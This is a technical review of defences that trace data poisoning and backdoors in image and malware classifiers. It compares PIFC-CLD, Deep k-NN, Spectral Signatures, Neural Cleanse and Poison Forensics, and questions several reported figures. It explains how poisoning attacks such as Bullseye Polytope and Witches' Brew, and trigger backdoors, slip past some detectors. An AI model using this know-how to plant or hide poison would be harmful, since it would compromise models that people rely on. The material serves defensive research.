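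Keeping only the nearest images could make the clustering much more reliable. K-means has trouble isolating a very small group, as Guo and colleagues' tests of Activation Clustering showed. Suppose a class of 5,000 images contains 25 poisoned ones, or 0.5%. If all 25 are among the 50 images nearest to the misclassified one, they make up half of the smaller pool. PIFC-CLD therefore uses the misclassified image both to narrow the pool and to select a cluster.

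The smaller pool can make the method miss poisoned images. In the invented example, the five nearest images are three poisoned and two clean, and the method still works. With $k = 3$, the pool contains only the poisoned images, but k-means still splits it, so the method flags one part and misses the rest. The choice of $k$ also limits recall more directly, because the method cannot flag more images than the pool contains.

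An investigator would want $k$ to be somewhat larger than the number of poisoned images, but doesn't know that number.

### The experiments

Abomakhleb and colleagues ran Bullseye Polytope on CIFAR-10 with poison ratios of 10% and 20%. For each pair of true class and wrong class, they used up to 30 test images that the network had originally classified correctly. They set the perturbation limit $\varepsilon$ to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and repeated runs with different random seeds.

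Precision was between 98% and 99% in most settings. Recall and F1 varied more:

| Neighbours ($k$) | Perturbation limit ($\varepsilon$) | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| 20–25 | 0.1–0.3 | Recall of at least 99% |
| 20–30 | 0.1–0.3 | F1 of 97–99% |
| 25 | 0.2 | Precision 99%, recall 95%, F1 96% |
| 35 | 0.3 | F1 of 99% |
| 40 | 0.3 | Recall of 83% |
| 60–70 | Not specified | F1 of 88–90% |

The third row is the main result in the abstract. At face value, the table suggests the method works very well with 20 to 35 neighbours and somewhat less well with more.

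Abomakhleb and colleagues attribute the decline to dilution. They argue that a pool of 20 or 30 images provides enough context to expose the poison, while a larger pool brings in the ordinary variety of the class and blurs the boundary between the clusters. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the decline is so abrupt. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, an F1 of 99% with 35 neighbours implies a recall of at least 97%, yet with 40 neighbours recall falls to 83%.

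The paper also attributes the lower F1 at 60 and 70 neighbours to false positives. But if precision stayed at 98–99% there, as it did in most settings, false positives were rare, and an F1 of 88–90% would mean that the method missed about a fifth of the poisoned data.

They attribute the effect of $\varepsilon$ to larger perturbations spreading the poison out and making it overlap with clean images. Aghakhani and colleagues found that raising $\varepsilon$ above 0.05 generally didn't bring the centre of the poison any closer to the test image, and their success rate stayed between about 40% and 43% up to 0.3. The individual images could still have spread out around an unchanged centre, since the attack doesn't control their spread, but neither team reports measuring it.

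All three limits are large compared with those in other recent tests. The benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues allowed a change of 8/255, or about 0.03 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Han and colleagues went up to 22/255, or about 0.09, which they described as an additional stronger setting. Even the weakest attack in the PIFC-CLD tests, with a limit of 0.1, allowed more distortion than these. A poisoned ship image that has been changed less may have features closer to those of ordinary ships, so the PIFC-CLD results may not hold for subtler poison.

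### Figures that do not fit together

The paper's strangest figures are for accuracy on clean test images. Abomakhleb and colleagues report that the poisoned model classified about 36.7% of these images correctly. After they removed the images PIFC-CLD had flagged and retrained, accuracy rose to 98.2%, which they present as evidence that the method repairs the model.

But Bullseye Polytope is meant to change the prediction for only one image. When Han and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images, which is 10% of one class, the attack succeeded in 95–100% of trials and accuracy stayed at about 94.6%. Even a model that misclassified every ship would lose only about ten percentage points, because ships are a tenth of the test set. An accuracy of 36.7% means the model was failing on most of the other classes too.

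The accuracy after retraining, by contrast, is surprisingly high. *Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016) introduced the type of network that PIFC-CLD's experiments reportedly used. Trained on clean data, that paper's network reached about 95.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 (a 4.17% error rate). Better training methods can exceed that, but removing poison would not by itself make a model more accurate than one that had never been poisoned.

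The 36.7% may be the share of attacked images that the model still classified correctly, rather than its test accuracy. The experiments used up to 30 test images for each pair of classes, and 11 out of 30 is 36.7%. This reading would make the figure much less odd, but it is only a guess, and 98.2% does not correspond to a whole number of images out of 30. Another possibility is that the first model trained badly, in which case much of the improvement came from retraining and not from removing poison. The paper does not report results for a second model retrained on all the data, including the poison, which would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

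The description of the network is also wrong somewhere. Abomakhleb and colleagues name it as WideResNet-28-10, which has 28 layers and is ten times as wide as the standard design, and give it 11,181,642 trainable parameters. Zagoruyko and Komodakis list 36.5 million for that network. The smaller number exactly matches a different one, ResNet-18, adapted for ten classes. PyTorch's *resnet18* has 11,689,512 parameters when it distinguishes 1,000 classes. Its last layer takes 512 features and therefore has $512 \times 1{,}000 + 1{,}000 = 513{,}000$ parameters. A ten-class version of that layer has $512 \times 10 + 10 = 5{,}130$, which gives

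$$11{,}689{,}512 - 513{,}000 + 5{,}130 = 11{,}181{,}642 .$$

An exact match to eight digits is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Either the experiments used ResNet-18, or somebody counted the parameters of the wrong model. This matters because the method relies on features, and ResNet-18 produces 512 per image while WideResNet-28-10 produces 640. The training description is also inconsistent, naming both stochastic gradient descent and Adam as the optimiser for the same model.

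The recall figures conflict as well. The abstract gives 95% for 25 neighbours and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, but the results section gives at least 99% for 20 to 25 neighbours at every value of $\varepsilon$. F1 in the same setting is 96% in the abstract and between 97% and 99% in the results section. The list of contributions gives an F1 of 95% without naming a setting. Precision of 99% and recall of 95% would normally give an F1 of 97%. Rounding could explain the 96%, but not the difference between 95% and 99% recall. The lower figures would still be very good, so this conflict weakens the case for the method less than the accuracy figures do.

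These results are harder to judge without knowing how many images were poisoned. The ratios of 10% and 20% can't refer to the whole training set if the attacker only altered existing images of one class. A single class is 10% of CIFAR-10, so the attacker would have to alter every ship to reach the lower ratio and could never reach the higher one. If the ratios refer to the target class, they mean 500 and 1,000 images in the full training set. In a small set like the one Aghakhani and colleagues used, they mean 5 and 10 out of 50. The original attack used exactly those numbers, which supports this reading, but a class of 50 images cannot supply 60 or 70 neighbours.

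Abomakhleb and colleagues add to the confusion by describing the best value of $k$ as between one and two times the class size, with 23 to 35 as the example. That example would require a class of about 20 images. The method also can't find more neighbours in a class than the class has images.

The paper also gives no success rate for the attack. That rate depends heavily on how the victim trains the model, which the paper does not make clear. Aghakhani and colleagues cite benchmark results from Schwarzschild and colleagues in which Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 85% of CIFAR-10 trials when the attacker knew the network that the victim later adapted, but in only 2.33% when the victim trained a network from scratch.

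### The comparison with Deep k-NN

Abomakhleb and colleagues present PIFC-CLD as more precise than Deep k-NN, a defence that removes a training sample if its label differs from the most common label among its nearest neighbours. They give a precision of about 20% for Deep k-NN and 98–99% for PIFC-CLD, but they did not run Deep k-NN. One passage that gives the 20% figure cites Nelson and colleagues' 2009 chapter on spam filters, which predates Deep k-NN by a decade.

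In *Bullseye Polytope*, Aghakhani and colleagues report the 20% precision from a very small test. With five poisoned images among 500, Deep k-NN removed about 26 images to stop the attack completely, and five of them were poisoned. With ten poisoned images, precision rose to about 33%, because the defence removed only about five more images in total. The 20% therefore depends on the small number of poisoned images. When Han and colleagues ran Deep k-NN against the same attack with 500 poisoned images, its average results corresponded to a precision of 26% to 54%.

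PIFC-CLD also uses more information than Deep k-NN. It starts from the misclassified image and the predicted class, while Deep k-NN screens the entire training set without any sign that something has gone wrong. The extra information very likely improves precision. A fair comparison would run both methods on the same poisoned data and give Deep k-NN the predicted class too.

### No verdict of "not poisoned"

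PIFC-CLD always flags a cluster, because k-means splits clean classes too and either version of the rule then selects one of the two clusters. The comparison of $d_1$ and $d_2$ has no cut-off that both clusters could fail to meet, although Abomakhleb and colleagues describe it as an implicit threshold. If the two distances were 50 and 51, the method would flag the first cluster just as it would if they were 0.9 and 6.0.

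This is a serious gap because most misclassifications aren't caused by poisoning. The network that Zagoruyko and Komodakis trained on clean data misclassifies about 417 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. An investigator who applied PIFC-CLD to each of those errors would get 417 lists of clean training images flagged as poisoned.

The lists might also look convincing when no data was poisoned. Suppose a model mistakes a cat for a dog simply because the cat looks like a dog. The nearer cluster would contain the dog images that most resemble the cat. Deleting those images and retraining could even correct the mistake, because fewer training examples would link that appearance to dogs. The model's owner could easily take this as confirmation that the images were poisoned and blame whoever supplied them.

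Abomakhleb and colleagues report no tests on ordinary errors or on unpoisoned models, so their results don't show how different such cases would look. A cut-off for the distance might help, since Bullseye Polytope is designed to put the centre of the poison almost exactly on the misclassified image. But the cut-off would have to suit the network, and in the version that keeps only the nearest neighbours, even clean images would be fairly close. A traceback method can also avoid the problem by checking whether the model would still make the error without the suspect samples and, if it would, returning no suspects. PIFC-CLD has no such step, so it is useful only once the owner has another reason to believe poisoning caused the error.

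### Cost and untested cases

The main attraction of PIFC-CLD is its simplicity. The investigator runs the network once over the images of a single class, performs one small clustering and compares two distances. It needs no gradients, no retraining and no records from the original training run, so an owner can use it on a model already in service. The result is also easy to explain to someone outside the field: the model placed these training images closest to the one it got wrong.

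Abomakhleb and colleagues rate the computation PIFC-CLD needs as low, Deep k-NN's as medium and Activation Clustering's as high, but give no running times. The low rating is believable because Han and colleagues took four minutes on one graphics card to run a ResNet-18-based network over all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and compare each with a small reference set, and PIFC-CLD would process only a tenth as many images. The contrast with Activation Clustering seems exaggerated, though, because that method also extracts features once and runs k-means with two clusters. It needs more computation mainly because it does this for every class, and because the owner may choose a test that requires retraining.

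PIFC-CLD and Activation Clustering both flag every member of a cluster, although the same comparison describes PIFC-CLD as tracing individual samples and Activation Clustering as identifying only clusters. Neither method ranks the images within a cluster, so an investigator who wants to inspect the most suspicious images first would have to add a step, such as sorting them by distance from the misclassified image.

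Abomakhleb and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one type of network and one dataset. They plan to try larger datasets, including ImageNet and the face collection CelebA, and other networks, including vision transformers. They also want to extend the method to federated learning and develop theoretical guarantees about what it can detect.

The paper does not list backdoors among the untested cases, and it sometimes describes its subject as backdoor detection. But its experiments used Bullseye Polytope, which has no trigger, so they never involved a misclassified image that contained one. With a backdoor, the shared trigger is the only reason to expect the method to work, because the attacker has not necessarily moved the centre of the poison onto the misclassified image. PIFC-CLD's results provide no evidence about how often the trigger is enough.

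## Four existing defences reused for traceback

The PIFC-CLD paper compares its method with Deep k-NN without running Deep k-NN. Shan and colleagues ran it and three other published defences on models that had already been attacked successfully, and counted the poisoned and clean samples that each defence flagged. They tested Spectral Signatures and Neural Cleanse on five backdoor attacks, and Deep k-NN and L2-norm outliers on two triggerless attacks, each with two datasets.

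The researchers meant the comparison to show that their own traceback method does better, so they had an interest in the result. Their method scored at least 98.4% precision and 96.8% recall on every attack. They don't give settings such as the number of neighbours or the cut-off for an outlier, but three of them helped create Neural Cleanse, so they knew at least one of the existing defences well.

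### Deep k-NN and L2-norm outliers

Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, proposed letting each training sample's neighbours vote on its label. If $N_k(i)$ is the set of the $k$ samples nearest to sample $i$ in feature space, and $y_i$ is its label, the defence flags the sample when

$$y_i \notin \operatorname{mode}\{\, y_j : j \in N_k(i) \,\},$$

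that is, when some other label is the most common among its neighbours. A triggerless attack that makes a model see a frog as a ship puts poisoned ships among the frogs in feature space, where the frogs should outvote them.

The vote fails if the poisoned ships are the local majority. Suppose five of them sit close together among the frogs. With $k = 3$, all three neighbours of a poisoned ship may be poisoned ships too, and their labels clear it. With $k = 11$, at most four neighbours are poisoned, so at least seven are frogs and the defence flags the ship. Peri and colleagues therefore want $k$ to be more than twice the number of poisoned samples. Since the defender doesn't know that number, they recommend one to two times the size of the largest class. (This may be the source of the PIFC-CLD paper's puzzling advice on $k$. Deep k-NN can follow it because it draws neighbours from every class.)

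A larger $k$ cannot help if the training set has too few images of the test image's true class. Aghakhani and colleagues found that most of the poison passed the vote when it outnumbered those images. They also attacked with photographs of flowers, which belong to no CIFAR-10 class, so no natural group of images surrounded the poison. With $k = 50$, the attack still succeeded 66% of the time, while the same setting stopped it completely for ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

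For each class, the L2-norm defence computes the centroid and flags a fixed fraction of the samples, those farthest from the centroid. A poisoned ship image with the features of a frog should be far from the other ships. But a large number of poisoned images pulls the centroid towards them. When Aghakhani and colleagues planted 25 poisoned images in a class of 50, removing 40% of the whole training set lowered the attack's success rate only from 75% to 70%.

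Shan and colleagues tested both defences on the Bullseye Polytope and Witches' Brew attacks. Witches' Brew alters images so that training on them pushes the model in the same direction as training on the test image with the wrong label. The second dataset, ImageNet, has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Attack and dataset | Deep k-NN: precision / recall | L2-norm outliers: precision / recall |
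|---|---|---|
| Bullseye Polytope, CIFAR-10 | 36.1% / 74.3% | 34.5% / 78.0% |
| Bullseye Polytope, ImageNet | 57.9% / 79.6% | 53.4% / 72.4% |
| Witches' Brew, CIFAR-10 | 49.3% / 53.9% | 52.1% / 42.8% |
| Witches' Brew, ImageNet | 53.5% / 47.2% | 51.3% / 44.3% |

Recall is lower on Witches' Brew, probably because that attack doesn't need to move the poison's features towards the test image. A poisoned ship image whose features stay near those of other ships has neighbours with the same label and may be no farther from the centroid than a clean one.

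Both defences clearly did better than random guessing, although Shan and colleagues describe the results as similar to it. Poison made up 1% of the training data in the Witches' Brew tests and 0.01% in the Bullseye Polytope tests, so flagging samples at random would give a precision of 1% or less. Even flagging at random within the target class would give only about 10% for Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10. Still, between 42% and 66% of the samples the defences flagged were clean, which is far too many for an investigator who wants to blame a supplier.

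They also say that the results agree with the Bullseye Polytope paper, which they cite as showing that existing defences don't work. But Aghakhani and colleagues found Deep k-NN quite effective, since it stopped the attack completely once $k$ was large enough. They criticised its low precision, which Han and colleagues also found.

Peri and colleagues' original results had the same weakness, though it was less visible. Against Convex Polytope, the predecessor of Bullseye Polytope, their defence removed all 510 poisoned images across 102 sets of five, but it also removed 4.3% of the clean images. In a training set of 500, that means removing about 21 clean images along with the five poisoned ones, a precision of roughly 19%.

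### Spectral Signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, looked for poison along a single direction in feature space. For each class, the defender subtracts the average features $\bar\phi$ from every sample's features and uses singular value decomposition to find the unit vector $v$ along which the results vary most. Each sample then gets the score

$$\tau_i = \big( (\phi(x_i) - \bar\phi) \cdot v \big)^2 .$$

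If the trigger shifts the poisoned samples' features far enough, the gap between poisoned and clean samples becomes the main source of variation in the class. Then $v$ points roughly along the gap and the poisoned samples get the highest scores. The defender removes 1.5 times as many samples as the attacker could have planted and retrains the model.

Tran and colleagues proved that this works if the gap between the two groups' means is large enough compared with the spread inside each group. With $\varepsilon$ as the poisoned share of the class, $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ as the clean and poisoned means, and $\sigma^2$ as the largest variance of either group in any direction, it is enough that

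$$\|\mu_D - \mu_W\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}, \qquad \varepsilon < \tfrac12 .$$

The proof requires the means to be at least about 7.7 standard deviations apart at a poisoned share of 10%, and about 24.5 at 1%. The method may still work with a smaller gap.

The limit of one half also matters because the scores separate poisoned from clean inputs less well as the poisoned share approaches it. If the gap between the clean and poisoned means has length $\Delta$ and lies along $v$, the class average is $\varepsilon\Delta$ from the clean mean and $(1-\varepsilon)\Delta$ from the poisoned mean. The score is the square of this distance, so the poisoned mean scores 81 times as high as the clean one at a poisoned share of 10%, but only four times as high at one third. At one half the two scores are equal, which would explain why Tamang's spectral scores were close to chance when half of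 a CIFAR-10 class was poisoned.

Shan and colleagues' backdoor tests included BadNets, by Gu and colleagues, and the Trojan attack, whose trigger is designed to excite particular neurons. They also used the eyeglasses trigger and an attack on EMBER, a dataset with information about Windows programs labelled malicious or benign.

| Attack and dataset | Spectral Signatures: precision / recall | Neural Cleanse: precision / recall |
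|---|---|---|
| BadNets, CIFAR-10 | 95.3% / 92.4% | 98.7% / 96.6% |
| BadNets, ImageNet | 96.0% / 93.7% | 91.1% / 97.2% |
| Trojan, VGGFace (2,622 people) | 93.1% / 89.8% | 94.8% / 97.4% |
| Eyeglasses, face photographs | 43.2% / 67.4% | 0% / 0% |
| Malware backdoor, EMBER | 2.1% / 15.1% | 0% / 0% |

The high scores for Spectral Signatures are harder to explain than the low ones. Shan and colleagues say poison made up 10% of the training data in the first four attacks. In CIFAR-10, that would make about half of the target class poison, and the method should fail at that proportion. In ImageNet, it would mean about 128,000 poisoned images in a class with only 1,300 clean ones. The clean images would then get the highest outlier scores, and an investigator could reach 99% precision and 100% recall by labelling the entire class as poison. The 10% may instead refer to the target class, which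 would make the results much easier to explain.

The cut-off must also have varied. Dividing recall by precision gives the number of accused samples for each poisoned one, which is about 0.97 for BadNets on CIFAR-10, 1.6 for the eyeglasses and 7 for malware. Tran and colleagues' rule is to accuse at least 1.5 samples for each poisoned one, so its precision can't exceed 67%. Shan and colleagues must have used a stricter rule for BadNets.

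The eyeglasses attack used ten classes and the same 10% rate as BadNets on CIFAR-10, so the amount of poison doesn't explain why the method did so much worse. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passananti and colleagues (2020) suggest that the features of clean photographs may already include those of a real object. They were discussing Activation Clustering, but this overlap would also hurt Spectral Signatures, because when the gap between clean and poisoned features is small, the main direction of variation is some ordinary difference between faces. In their test with a sunglasses trigger, the method found about 41% of the poison. Their paper shares three authors with Shan and colleagues, so the result isn't independent support.

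The malware result has independent support. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), who devised the attack in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, also tested an adapted version of Spectral Signatures on it. They used 32 important properties of each program in place of the network's features, and removed the 15% of benign-labelled programs with the highest scores. In the neural-network tests, this caught 904 to 906 of the 6,000 poisoned programs, along with 45,000 clean ones. Removing 15% at random would have caught about 900 poisoned programs.

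In two of the three versions of the attack, Isolation Forest, a general anomaly detector, used the same 32 properties and caught all 6,000 poisoned programs. The poison stood out in those cases, but apparently not along the main direction of variation. Benign software is very diverse, so ordinary differences between programs could easily outweigh the trigger. The third version hid the poison in crowded regions of benign software, and Isolation Forest caught only 175 of the poisoned programs.

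### Neural Cleanse

Neural Cleanse begins with the model and not the training data. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, search for the smallest patch that makes the model assign almost any image to a given class. The patch has a pattern $\delta$ and a mask $m$, which sets how strongly it covers each pixel. For class $c$ the search minimises

$$\ell\big(c,\; f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot\delta)\big) + \lambda \|m\|_1$$

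over a set of clean images $x$. Here $f$ is the model, $\ell$ is the classification loss, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $\lambda$ controls how much the search favours small patches. A backdoor gives the model a shortcut into the target class, so that class should need an unusually small patch.

To decide what counts as unusual, Wang, Yao and colleagues take the patch size $s_c = \|m\|_1$ for each class and calculate

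$$\frac{|s_c - \operatorname{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \times \operatorname{MAD}(s)},$$

where MAD is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. They treat a class as backdoored if its patch is smaller than the median and this index is above 2.

For traceback, Shan and colleagues compared the activations $a$ that the reconstructed trigger produces with the activations $b_i$ of each training sample, using the cosine similarity

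$$\cos(a, b_i) = \frac{a \cdot b_i}{\|a\|\,\|b_i\|} .$$

They flagged samples as poisoned if they scored above a cut-off set with a small amount of clean data. Comparing activations makes sense because the reconstructed trigger may not look like the real one. In the Trojan models that Wang, Yao and colleagues examined, it was much smaller and in a different part of the image, but it still activated the neurons involved in the backdoor. In one model, those neurons' average activation was 2.1 for clean images, 8.1 with the reconstructed trigger and 17.1 with the real one. Cosine similarity depends on the pattern of activations, not their overall strength, so the reconstructed trigger can still match the real one even if it produces weaker activations.

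The method scored zero on the eyeglasses and the malware because it found no trigger to compare. (Strictly, precision is undefined when a method flags nothing.) It searches for a fixed patch in a fixed place, while real glasses move and turn with the face. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues criticise trigger reconstruction in general for assuming a static pattern. Large triggers are also difficult to detect. On 32-by-32-pixel traffic signs, the index fell below 2 when the trigger grew beyond 14 by 14 pixels. Wenger and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse detected only 10% of models with a sunglasses backdoor, and none with a bandana backdoor.

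The outlier test can't work for malware in its original form because there are only two classes. The median of two patch sizes lies halfway between them, so each is exactly one MAD away and the index is always $1/1.4826$, or about 0.67, however much the sizes differ. Severi and colleagues also note that Neural Cleanse was designed for problems with many classes.

Shan and colleagues did not try Neural Cleanse on the triggerless attacks. Zhu, Ning and colleagues point out that such methods fail when an attack targets particular samples without a trigger, because there is no trigger to reconstruct.

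### The evidence left unused

As Shan and colleagues describe them, none of the four adapted defences uses the misclassified input. Deep k-NN, L2-norm outliers and Spectral Signatures examine only the training data, so they would flag the same samples whichever misclassification was being investigated. If two attackers had poisoned the model separately, the results could mix their samples. Neural Cleanse does search for a trigger that causes misclassifications, but it reconstructs that trigger from clean images even when the investigator has a photograph of the real one.

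The wrong label alone could have helped, because it identifies the class the attacker was aiming for. Neural Cleanse would then not need its outlier test, and the L2-norm defence could have much higher precision. In tests with five poisoned ships in a training set of 500 images, Aghakhani and colleagues removed the most distant 10% of every class, or 50 images in total. On average these included 4.96 of the poisoned ships, a precision of about 10%. Only five of the 50 images were ships, so an investigator who knew that the model had mistaken a frog for a ship could have flagged just those five, with precision and recall of about 99%.

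That result depends on choosing the right fraction. Flagging the most distant 20% of the ships would have added five clean images and cut precision to 50%. When half the ships were poisoned, distance from the centroid was no longer a reliable way to find the poison, and knowing the class would not fix that. Distance from the misclassified frog might still work in that case, because the attack is designed to centre the poison on the frog.

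## Poison Forensics: clustering gradients and testing each cluster

Poison Forensics, Shan and colleagues' traceback method, divides the training samples into two clusters, removes one cluster's influence from the model, and checks whether the model still misclassifies the input. If the model's confidence in the wrong answer doesn't drop, the method rules out that cluster as poisoned. It then splits the remaining samples and repeats the test until it can't rule out any more, and identifies the samples that are left as poison.

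Shan and colleagues test groups because a poisoning attack usually depends on many samples, and removing any single one would barely change the prediction. Testing every group is impractical, since even 50 samples have more than $10^{15}$ subsets. Clustering reduces the choice to two groups at a time. The method starts from the whole training set, so unlike PIFC-CLD it doesn't rely on the poison having the predicted label.

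### From samples to gradients

For each training sample $x$, the investigator computes

$$\nabla_\theta \; \ell\big(F(x),\, u\big) .$$

Here $F$ is the trained model, $\theta$ is the set of parameters in its final layer, $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, and $u$ is a label that gives every class the same probability. Shan and colleagues call $u$ the "NULL" label because it represents having learned nothing from $x$. Moving $\theta$ against this gradient makes the model less sure about $x$, so two samples with similar gradients probably influenced the model in similar ways.

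For a standard final layer, the gradient has a simple form. If $\phi(x)$ is the vector of penultimate features and $p(x)$ the vector of predicted probabilities, the gradient for the layer's weights is

$$\big(p(x) - u\big)\,\phi(x)^{\top} .$$

This makes the mapping close to ordinary feature clustering. If the model predicts the label of every training sample with near certainty, as networks often do after training, the gradients of two samples $x$ and $x'$ with the same label are about $\sqrt{1-1/C}\;\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|$ apart, where $C$ is the number of classes. For ten classes, that is about 0.95 times the distance between their features. Within one class, gradients and features therefore produce nearly the same clusters, except where the model's confidence varies.

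A clean frog and a poisoned ship with identical features $\phi$ have gradients $\sqrt{2}\,\|\phi\|$ apart because their labels differ. The investigator can therefore cluster the whole training set without mixing the poisoned ships with frogs that have similar features.

Shan and colleagues used normalised distances to measure how well the gradients separated clean and poisoned samples. In the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, the average poisoned sample was 0.19 from the centroid of the poisoned data and 0.65 from the centroid of the clean data. The difference was smaller for the eyeglasses attack, with distances of 0.39 and 0.62. Bullseye Polytope's poison was even harder to separate, and lay between groups of clean samples.

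On large models, Poison Forensics saves computation by using a random 1% of the final layer's weights. Keeping 0.1% or 5% made almost no difference to precision or recall. It then forms two clusters with mini-batch k-means, which processes the data in small batches.

### Unlearning a cluster to test it

Let $D$ be the full training set, $G$ one of the two clusters, and $F^-$ the model without $G$. As before, $x_t$ is the misclassified input and $c$ the wrong class that the model assigned to it. The investigator clears $G$ if

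$$\ell\big(F(x_t),\, c\big) \;\ge\; \ell\big(F^-(x_t),\, c\big) .$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to $c$, so a low loss means the model gives the wrong answer a high probability.

Retraining a network from scratch for every cluster would take too long, so the investigator approximates $F^-$ by fine-tuning the existing model to solve

$$\min_{F} \left( \sum_{(x,y)\in G} \ell\big(F(x),\, u\big) \;+ \sum_{(x,y)\in D\setminus G} \ell\big(F(x),\, y\big) \right) .$$

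The first sum pushes the model towards giving every class equal probability on each sample in the cluster. The second keeps the model fitted to the labels of all the other samples.

In one round of testing on the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, the average loss on the misclassified input started at 0.09, which corresponds to a probability of about 91% for the wrong class. Unlearning a clean cluster lowered the loss to 0.02, a probability of about 98%, so the method ruled out that cluster as a source of the poison. Unlearning the poisoned cluster raised the loss to 6.91, a probability of about 0.1%, so the method kept that cluster as a possible source.

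In the next round, k-means splits only the samples still under suspicion. Each test restarts from the original model and unlearns one cluster, so the samples cleared earlier stay in the data the model must fit.

The BadNets tests took 3.2 rounds on average. Poison made up 10% of that training set, so the pool had to shrink tenfold, or about 3.2 halvings. Bullseye Polytope took 10.7 rounds on the same dataset. Its poison was 0.01% of the data, or five images in 50,000, so the pool had to shrink by a factor of 10,000. The losses in that attack followed the same pattern, falling from 0.61 to 0.39 without a clean cluster and rising to 8.81 without a poisoned one.

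Why the method stops at the right moment is less obvious. Once the pool contains only poison, k-means still splits it in two. If the investigator retrained the model without one half, the other half might keep the backdoor working, and the test would wrongly mark thousands of poisoned samples as clean. This worry is realistic because in *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), retraining without 80% of the manipulated data did not remove the harm, even though the manipulated samples were only 1% of the training set.

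The fine-tuning step avoids this problem because it doesn't just leave the cluster out, but trains the model to give every class equal probability on one half of the poison while still predicting the target class on the other. If the model can't tell the halves apart, the best it can do with ten classes is give the target class a probability of 55%. The loss is then about 0.60, well above 0.09, and the method stops. An approximation can therefore work better here than exact unlearning. *UTrace* reports a related result, that exact unlearning makes it easier for an attacker to hide poison among several suppliers.

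### The theorem behind the test

Shan and colleagues justify the test with a theorem about mixtures of clean and poisoned data. Let $\alpha$ be the clean share of the training data, and $\alpha^-$ the clean share after removing $G$. Let $L_b$ be a model's average loss on clean inputs, and $L_p$ its average loss on attack inputs, scored against the label the attacker wants. The theorem assumes that training always finds the model with the lowest possible average loss on its mixture. $F$ is then the best model for the original mixture and $F^-$ for the new one, so

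$$\alpha L_b(F) + (1-\alpha)L_p(F) \le \alpha L_b(F^-) + (1-\alpha)L_p(F^-),$$

$$\alpha^- L_b(F^-) + (1-\alpha^-)L_p(F^-) \le \alpha^- L_b(F) + (1-\alpha^-)L_p(F) .$$

Multiplying the first line by $\alpha^-$ and the second by $\alpha$, then adding them, eliminates $L_b$ and leaves

$$(\alpha - \alpha^-)\,\big(L_p(F) - L_p(F^-)\big) \ge 0 .$$

If the attack works better after $G$ is removed, the remaining data must contain at least as large a share of poison as before.

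$G$ can pass this test and still contain poison. Suppose 5,000 of 50,000 samples are poisoned, and k-means produces a cluster of 20,000 that contains 500 of them. Removing it leaves 4,500 poisoned samples among 30,000, so the poisoned share rises from 10% to 15%. The cluster can therefore pass, and the method never checks those 500 samples again. Shan and colleagues say that the clusters they cleared always contained only clean data. This can't be strictly true, because the method missed some poison in every task, and it can only miss samples that it has cleared.

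The theorem's proof also has a gap. The theorem includes ties, where removing $G$ leaves the loss on the poison unchanged, but the proof does not cover them. In a tie the second factor is zero, so the inequality holds for any $\alpha^-$.

A different theorem, in *UTrace*, shows how ties can arise. If a model is flexible enough to fit the clean and poisoned data equally well at the same time, removing some but not all of the poison doesn't change the model's best loss on the poison. Backdoors can satisfy this condition because the trigger lets the model treat clean and poisoned inputs separately. Removing half the poison would then pass the test even though it makes the remaining data cleaner.

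A second version of Shan and colleagues' theorem covers training on a finite sample with stochastic gradient descent. It requires a convex loss that never changes too steeply and a convex, bounded set of possible models, conditions that deep networks don't meet. It also replaces the zero in the comparison with a margin that depends on $\alpha$ and $\alpha^-$, neither of which the investigator knows.

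Both versions describe the average loss over all attack inputs and a model trained without $G$, whereas the investigator has one input and a fine-tuned model. Evan Rose, first author on *UTrace*, questioned both substitutions in seminar slides about the paper. Rose accepted that a single input can represent the rest in BadNets, but was less sure about more sophisticated attacks. Rose also raised the possibility that fine-tuning isn't really unlearning, because the model might still detect the trigger and merely learn to respond by giving every class equal probability.

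For the attacks where Shan and colleagues report losses, those losses count against that explanation. An even guess among ten classes has a loss of about 2.30. The losses after unlearning the poison are much higher, at 6.91 and 8.81, so the model must have become confident in some other class, presumably the correct one.

Approximate unlearning has a poor record of removing the effects of poison. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning algorithms and gave each a complete list of the poisoned samples. None removed the effects of all the attacks tested, which included the gradient-matching technique behind Witches' Brew. Traceback requires less of unlearning, which only has to raise the loss on the misclassified input. But if unlearning the poison doesn't raise that loss, the method wrongly classifies the poisoned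 samples as benign.

### Results in 2022

Shan and colleagues presented their results at the USENIX Security conference in August 2022. They tested six attacks on five datasets, in nine combinations, with 1,000 misclassifications for each:

| Attack and dataset | Precision | Recall | Minutes per traceback |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 98.9% | 11.2 |
| BadNets, ImageNet | 99.1% | 99.1% | 142.5 |
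| Trojan, VGGFace | 99.8% | 99.9% | 208.9 |
| Eyeglasses, face photographs | 99.5% | 97.1% | 2.1 |
| Bullseye Polytope, CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 96.8% | 19.2 |
| Bullseye Polytope, ImageNet | 99.3% | 97.4% | 202.0 |
| Witches' Brew, CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 96.8% | 21.4 |
| Witches' Brew, ImageNet | 99.1% | 97.9% | 194.3 |
| Malware backdoor, EMBER | 99.2% | 98.2% | 57.7 |

The method did about as well on the eyeglasses and malware backdoors, which defeated the older defences, as on the simpler attacks. The Bullseye Polytope result on CIFAR-10 is impressive because the method had to find five images among 50,000. The high scores on Witches' Brew also matter because that attack doesn't need to place its poison near the test image. The gradient formula above implies that the poisoned images still differed from the clean ones in their features or in the model's confidence.

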